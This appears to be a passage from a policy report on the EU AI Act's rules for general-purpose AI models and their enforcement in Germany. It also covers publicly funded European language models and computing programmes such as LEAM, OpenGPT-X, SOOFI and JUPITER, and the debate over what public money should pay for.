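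Defenders of thresholds, such as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, accept that computing power is an imprecise measure and recommend it only as a first filter. A developer can calculate it before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. The Act partly follows this logic. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as test results or the number of business users, and can change the threshold itself. These powers are a reasonable answer to the imprecision as long as the Commission uses them. If it doesn't, a capable model trained with less computing power than the threshold will escape the duties.

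### The code of practice and enforcement

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, explains how to meet the duties. It is separate from the later code on marking AI output.

Its transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter commits companies to follow machine-readable instructions that bar their data-collecting programs from a website. The longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires companies to examine at least four dangers: loss of human control over the AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

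OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but the Act's legal duties still apply to it.

For the first year, the Commission could not impose penalties. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can be as high as those for violating Article 50. A fine in the first few months would be surprising, because the Commission must first gather evidence and hear the company.

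### Supervision in Germany and the delay

National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission is responsible for the general-purpose models themselves. Member states should have named their authorities by August 2025, but the Bundestag passed the law setting up Germany's supervision only in June 2026, as ntv reported in *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026). The law took effect on 29 July, Schäfer writes in *Bundesnetzagentur* on the technology site ComputerBase.

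The law gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates energy and telecommunications networks. The agency is supposed to promote innovation as well as supervise companies. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed the decision to concentrate supervision in one place but called for the agency to build up its capacity quickly (*KI-MIG*). Lemke and colleagues had also pointed out in March that the agency had received many new digital tasks in recent years without a matching number of new posts.

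The agency will have to wait to do some of its most important work. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. Its main reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. Lemke and colleagues objected that many of these systems are already in use and will remain dangerous while the duties are postponed.

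In 2026, the Parliament and the Council agreed to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as education and recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The provider of a new language model therefore already has to document it, but a company that turns the model into a program for marking exams does not yet have to meet the strict rules that Albrecht mentioned in 2023.

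## What did the paper say about research and public infrastructure, and what followed?

Early in the TAB paper, Albrecht reports that in 2023 even specialists who understood how a language model is built could not scientifically explain its behaviour, let alone predict it. Most of the research needs he names on pages 88 and 90 follow from this: a better theory of how the models work, research on built-in bias, and meaningful benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems). Audits of AI systems also need technical tools, but Albrecht notes that technology alone is not enough.

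Albrecht reports repeated calls for research that combines social and computer science. For example, a computer scientist can measure how often recruitment software rejects applicants with Turkish names, but it takes lawyers and social scientists to judge whether a difference from other applicants amounts to discrimination. Albrecht also lists continuous monitoring and closer links between research and regulation. He notes that the big IT companies had whole departments for data protection, while their work on ethical questions lagged behind.

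The part on research policy is two paragraphs long. Albrecht names no budget, programme or responsible ministry, and he does not ask for a German language model or a new supercomputer.

### Concentration

Albrecht reported that five companies had developed the 24 best-known generative models: OpenAI, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), Meta, Runway and Nvidia. Universities had developed only two models without help from industry, and these were presumably not among the 24.

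The main cause was the cost of training. Companies had better access than universities to data, computing power and experts, and the few that could afford large models were mostly powerful already. Their users then supplied them with more data, which strengthened their position. Microsoft invested about $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion in January 2023. Private investment in AI in 2022 totalled $2.3 billion in Germany and $47.3 billion in the US, according to Stanford University figures in a Bundestag document.

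Albrecht sees a particular risk for science, which needs data and the capacity to process them. He compares the situation to academic publishing, where researchers have come to depend on a few large publishers.

### LEAM, BLOOM and a "CERN" for AI

Albrecht mentions three attempts to counter this concentration, one of them only as a link in a footnote, and recommends none of them.

The industry association KI Bundesverband had started the LEAM initiative (Large European AI Models) in 2021. Germany's economics ministry then commissioned the association's feasibility study, *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* (2023). The association and its partners proposed a German computing centre with about 4,500 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. They expected this to match what the large American cloud companies had at the time. A computer of that size could train a model like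 GPT-3 in about a week to a week and a half.

They estimated the cost at €380 million over four years. Hardware would cost €260 million, electricity €77 million and a staff of 60 about €36 million, with rent making up the rest. Alternatively, the centre could buy computing time from an outside company for about €59 million a year, or roughly €240 million over four years, but it would get only 60% of the capacity.

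The plan took account of EU state aid law, which restricts subsidies that favour particular companies. It reserved 80% of the computing time for research and open-source development, including by companies, free or at low prices. The centre would sell the other 20% commercially. At the study's price of €2.25 per GPU-hour, that would bring in about €17.7 million a year (the study gives €14.5 million, which does not match its own figures). Even the higher amount would cover less than a fifth of the annual cost, so the centre would have needed permanent support from the state or other backers.

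More than 1,000 researchers from many disciplines had already developed a language model, BLOOM, with public support. They chose the training texts carefully and tested the output for bias. With 176 billion parameters, BLOOM was about as large as GPT-3, and researchers could use it freely. It showed that a public project could build a large model, but it was little help to a German authority or company because its 46 languages did not include German.

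The footnote links to a petition in which LAION, a German non-profit association, called for a "CERN" for open-source AI. LAION wanted several governments to pay for a shared research facility with 100,000 AI chips, more than twenty times as many as LEAM had proposed.

### Publicly funded models

A smaller German project, OpenGPT-X, was already under way with about €14 million from the economics ministry. In November 2024 the partners released Teuken-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model they had trained from scratch in all 24 official EU languages. About half of the training text was not in English. In the developers' tests, Teuken was competitive with other models of its size. That is useful for smaller European languages, but Teuken was still far behind the best commercial systems.

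The next project, SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models), received €20 million from the same ministry for the period to July 2026, according to the KI Bundesverband (2025). Six research institutions and two start-ups set out to build a model with 100 billion parameters, according to heise online's *Soofi*. Their first model, Soofi S, is about a third that size.

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues trained Soofi S, the model described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), between 24 March and 13 May 2026 on up to 512 Nvidia GPUs. They used about 27 trillion tokens, with a deliberately high share of German. In many of its layers, the model selects six out of 128 small networks for each token, so it uses only 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters at a time, which reduces the computation needed to run it.

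Soofi S performs about as well on average in German and English as conventional open models with 14 to 27 billion parameters. With long inputs, it generates text eight to nine times faster per GPU than they do. It also beats the other European models in the comparison, some of which are much larger. This is a good result for €20 million, though the comparison is with mid-sized open models, not the leading commercial ones.

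The team calls Soofi S "sovereign" because they trained it in Germany under European rules and plan to publish it with a detailed account of its data. The chips and the architecture are American, however. The team used the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged so that existing software could run the model immediately and a comparison with Nvidia's own version would show what difference the German data make. As of mid-October 2026, the project had not yet released the model generally and was testing it with industrial partners.

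SOOFI resembles the cheaper version of the LEAM plan because it relies on computing capacity from an outside company, Deutsche Telekom. The two are also directly linked through the KI Bundesverband, which coordinates SOOFI. No source connects SOOFI to the TAB paper, although Kristian Kersting, who advises the project, was one of the experts at the Bundestag's session in April 2023.

### Computing capacity

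Germany now has far more AI chips than LEAM asked for, but they are in different places and serve different users. The largest public system is JUPITER at the Jülich research centre, which opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. It was the first European computer to reach a billion billion calculations per second. Scientists apply for computing time, and language-model projects compete with projects in fields such as climate research, so JUPITER is not the dedicated centre for language models LEAM wanted.

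| Programme | Money | Capacity or result | Status in late 2026 | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGPT-X | about €14 million | Teuken-7B | Released in 2024 | Research, companies |
| SOOFI | €20 million | Soofi S | Trained; in tests with industry | Companies, authorities, research |
| JUPITER | about €500 million, including operation | about 24,000 chips | In operation | Mainly research |
| Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud | about €1 billion, private | up to 10,000 chips | In operation since February 2026 | Paying customers |
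| EU AI factories | part of about €10 billion for EU supercomputing and AI, 2021–2027 | 19 sites | Network in operation, still expanding | Start-ups, smaller companies, research |
| German cooperation with Nvidia | reportedly hundreds of millions | not yet known | Announced in October 2026 | Industry, robotics |
| EU AI gigafactories | about €30 billion planned | at least 100,000 chips per site | Bidding opened in July 2026 | Developers of large models |

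The last two rows of the table are plans, and the largest sum is the least certain. The EU wants up to seven gigafactories, each about four times as powerful as the largest data centres now running in the EU. The EU and member states would pay about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. Stan (2026) writes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion had firm backing when bidding opened on 30 July. Each site would have as many chips as LAION wanted for its "CERN". But because private investors would provide two thirds of the money, the gigafactories will need paying customers, and research institutes can't count on the free access that LAION had in mind.

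The line between research funding and industrial subsidy isn't always clear. SOOFI is a research project, but Leibniz University Hannover gave Telekom the project's computing contract, worth tens of millions according to TelecomDrive's *Telekom trains the language model of the future in its AI factory*. The researchers get computing time, and Telekom gets an important early customer for its new data centre. At the AI factories, start-ups and smaller companies can use public computers free of charge for some projects. This helps them compete with larger companies, but it is a form of business support even when it is described as innovation.

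### What the AI Act contributes

This money comes from national budgets, EU research and digital programmes, and EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. The ministry's grant for SOOFI draws on NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The AI Act provides none of the money, but it affects research in other ways.

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, though not tests under real-world conditions. A university can therefore train a model and study its bias without meeting the obligations of model providers. The exemption ends when a developer places the model on the market, even free of charge.

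Soofi S will probably reach that point when the consortium releases it. Its training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, calculated as six per active parameter per token. That is above the Commission's guide value for general-purpose models and about 5% of the threshold for systemic risk. As an open-source model, it would have only the lighter duties, and the team plans to publish more about its data than the required summary would contain.

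Regulatory sandboxes are intended for companies that want to bring a system to market and let them develop and test it under an authority's guidance for a limited time. A company can find out, for example, whether its program for marking exams counts as high-risk and what evidence it will need. This gives participants legal certainty, but they don't receive computing time. If a company follows the guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for violating the Act, but the company remains liable for damage to others. Smaller companies can normally take part for free. Every member state has to take part in at least one sandbox, although the Digital Omnibus postponed the original deadline of August 2026.

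The scientific panel comes closest to the link between research and regulation that Albrecht suggested. Its independent experts advise the Commission's AI Office, help develop tests for general-purpose models, and can issue a formal alert if they suspect a model poses a systemic risk. The Commission can then investigate. This lets researchers influence enforcement, but only if they sit on the panel or the Commission consults them. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from large online platforms, but the AI Act gives researchers no similar right to examine commercial language models.

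### What should public money pay for?

In the LEAM study, the KI Bundesverband argued for European base models, which are general models that others can build on. Its president, Jörg Bienert, wrote that only those who master the technology can decide how to use it, and he pointed to Europe's failed attempt to build an alternative to Google's search engine. Another reason is that the leading models learn mostly from American English, which affects their quality in other languages, according to a briefing for the Austrian Parliament. The association has an interest in the matter, since its members develop AI and would benefit from cheap computing.

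The Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a German think tank on public-sector IT, considers the risk of dependence manageable for the federal administration because the administration mostly runs its language models on its own hardware and can replace them with moderate effort. This argument is convincing for models that an authority has already downloaded, because no foreign company can switch them off. It is less reassuring for a business that uses a commercial model over the internet, and it depends on companies elsewhere continuing to publish good models.

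*Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) collects comments from several researchers on the German government's announcement of its cooperation with Nvidia. Patrick Glauner of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology would put less effort into ever larger language models and more into efficient models and applications in industry and robotics, where German companies have valuable data. He sees a shortage of capital and entrepreneurship as a bigger problem than a shortage of computing power. Björn Ommer of LMU Munich warns that leading language models take far more resources to develop, run and secure than models for other kinds of data.

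The growth in planned computing power supports this scepticism about a race for the largest models. In 2023 the LEAM partners thought 4,500 GPUs would be enough to catch up, and the EU now plans sites with over twenty times as many chips, each much faster. But favouring applications still leaves open what the state should pay for, because a manufacturer that expects to earn money from a better robot has good reason to finance it without a subsidy.

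That reason is much weaker for independent evaluation, which is the use of public money that best fits Albrecht's agenda. A developer gains little from paying for tests that might reveal bias in its product, while customers, authorities and competitors benefit from the results. Evaluation is also comparatively cheap. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, a tiny fraction of the planned spending on gigafactories.

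Evaluators still need computing power and people who know how to train models, so the state can't fund only testing. An open base model can help with research and training. Droste and colleagues plan to publish intermediate versions of Soofi S, along with the training code and a breakdown of the data. Researchers could use these to find out when during training a bias appears, which they can't do with a commercial model whose developer releases only the finished version. The economics ministry could require developers to publish the same material for any model it funds in future.
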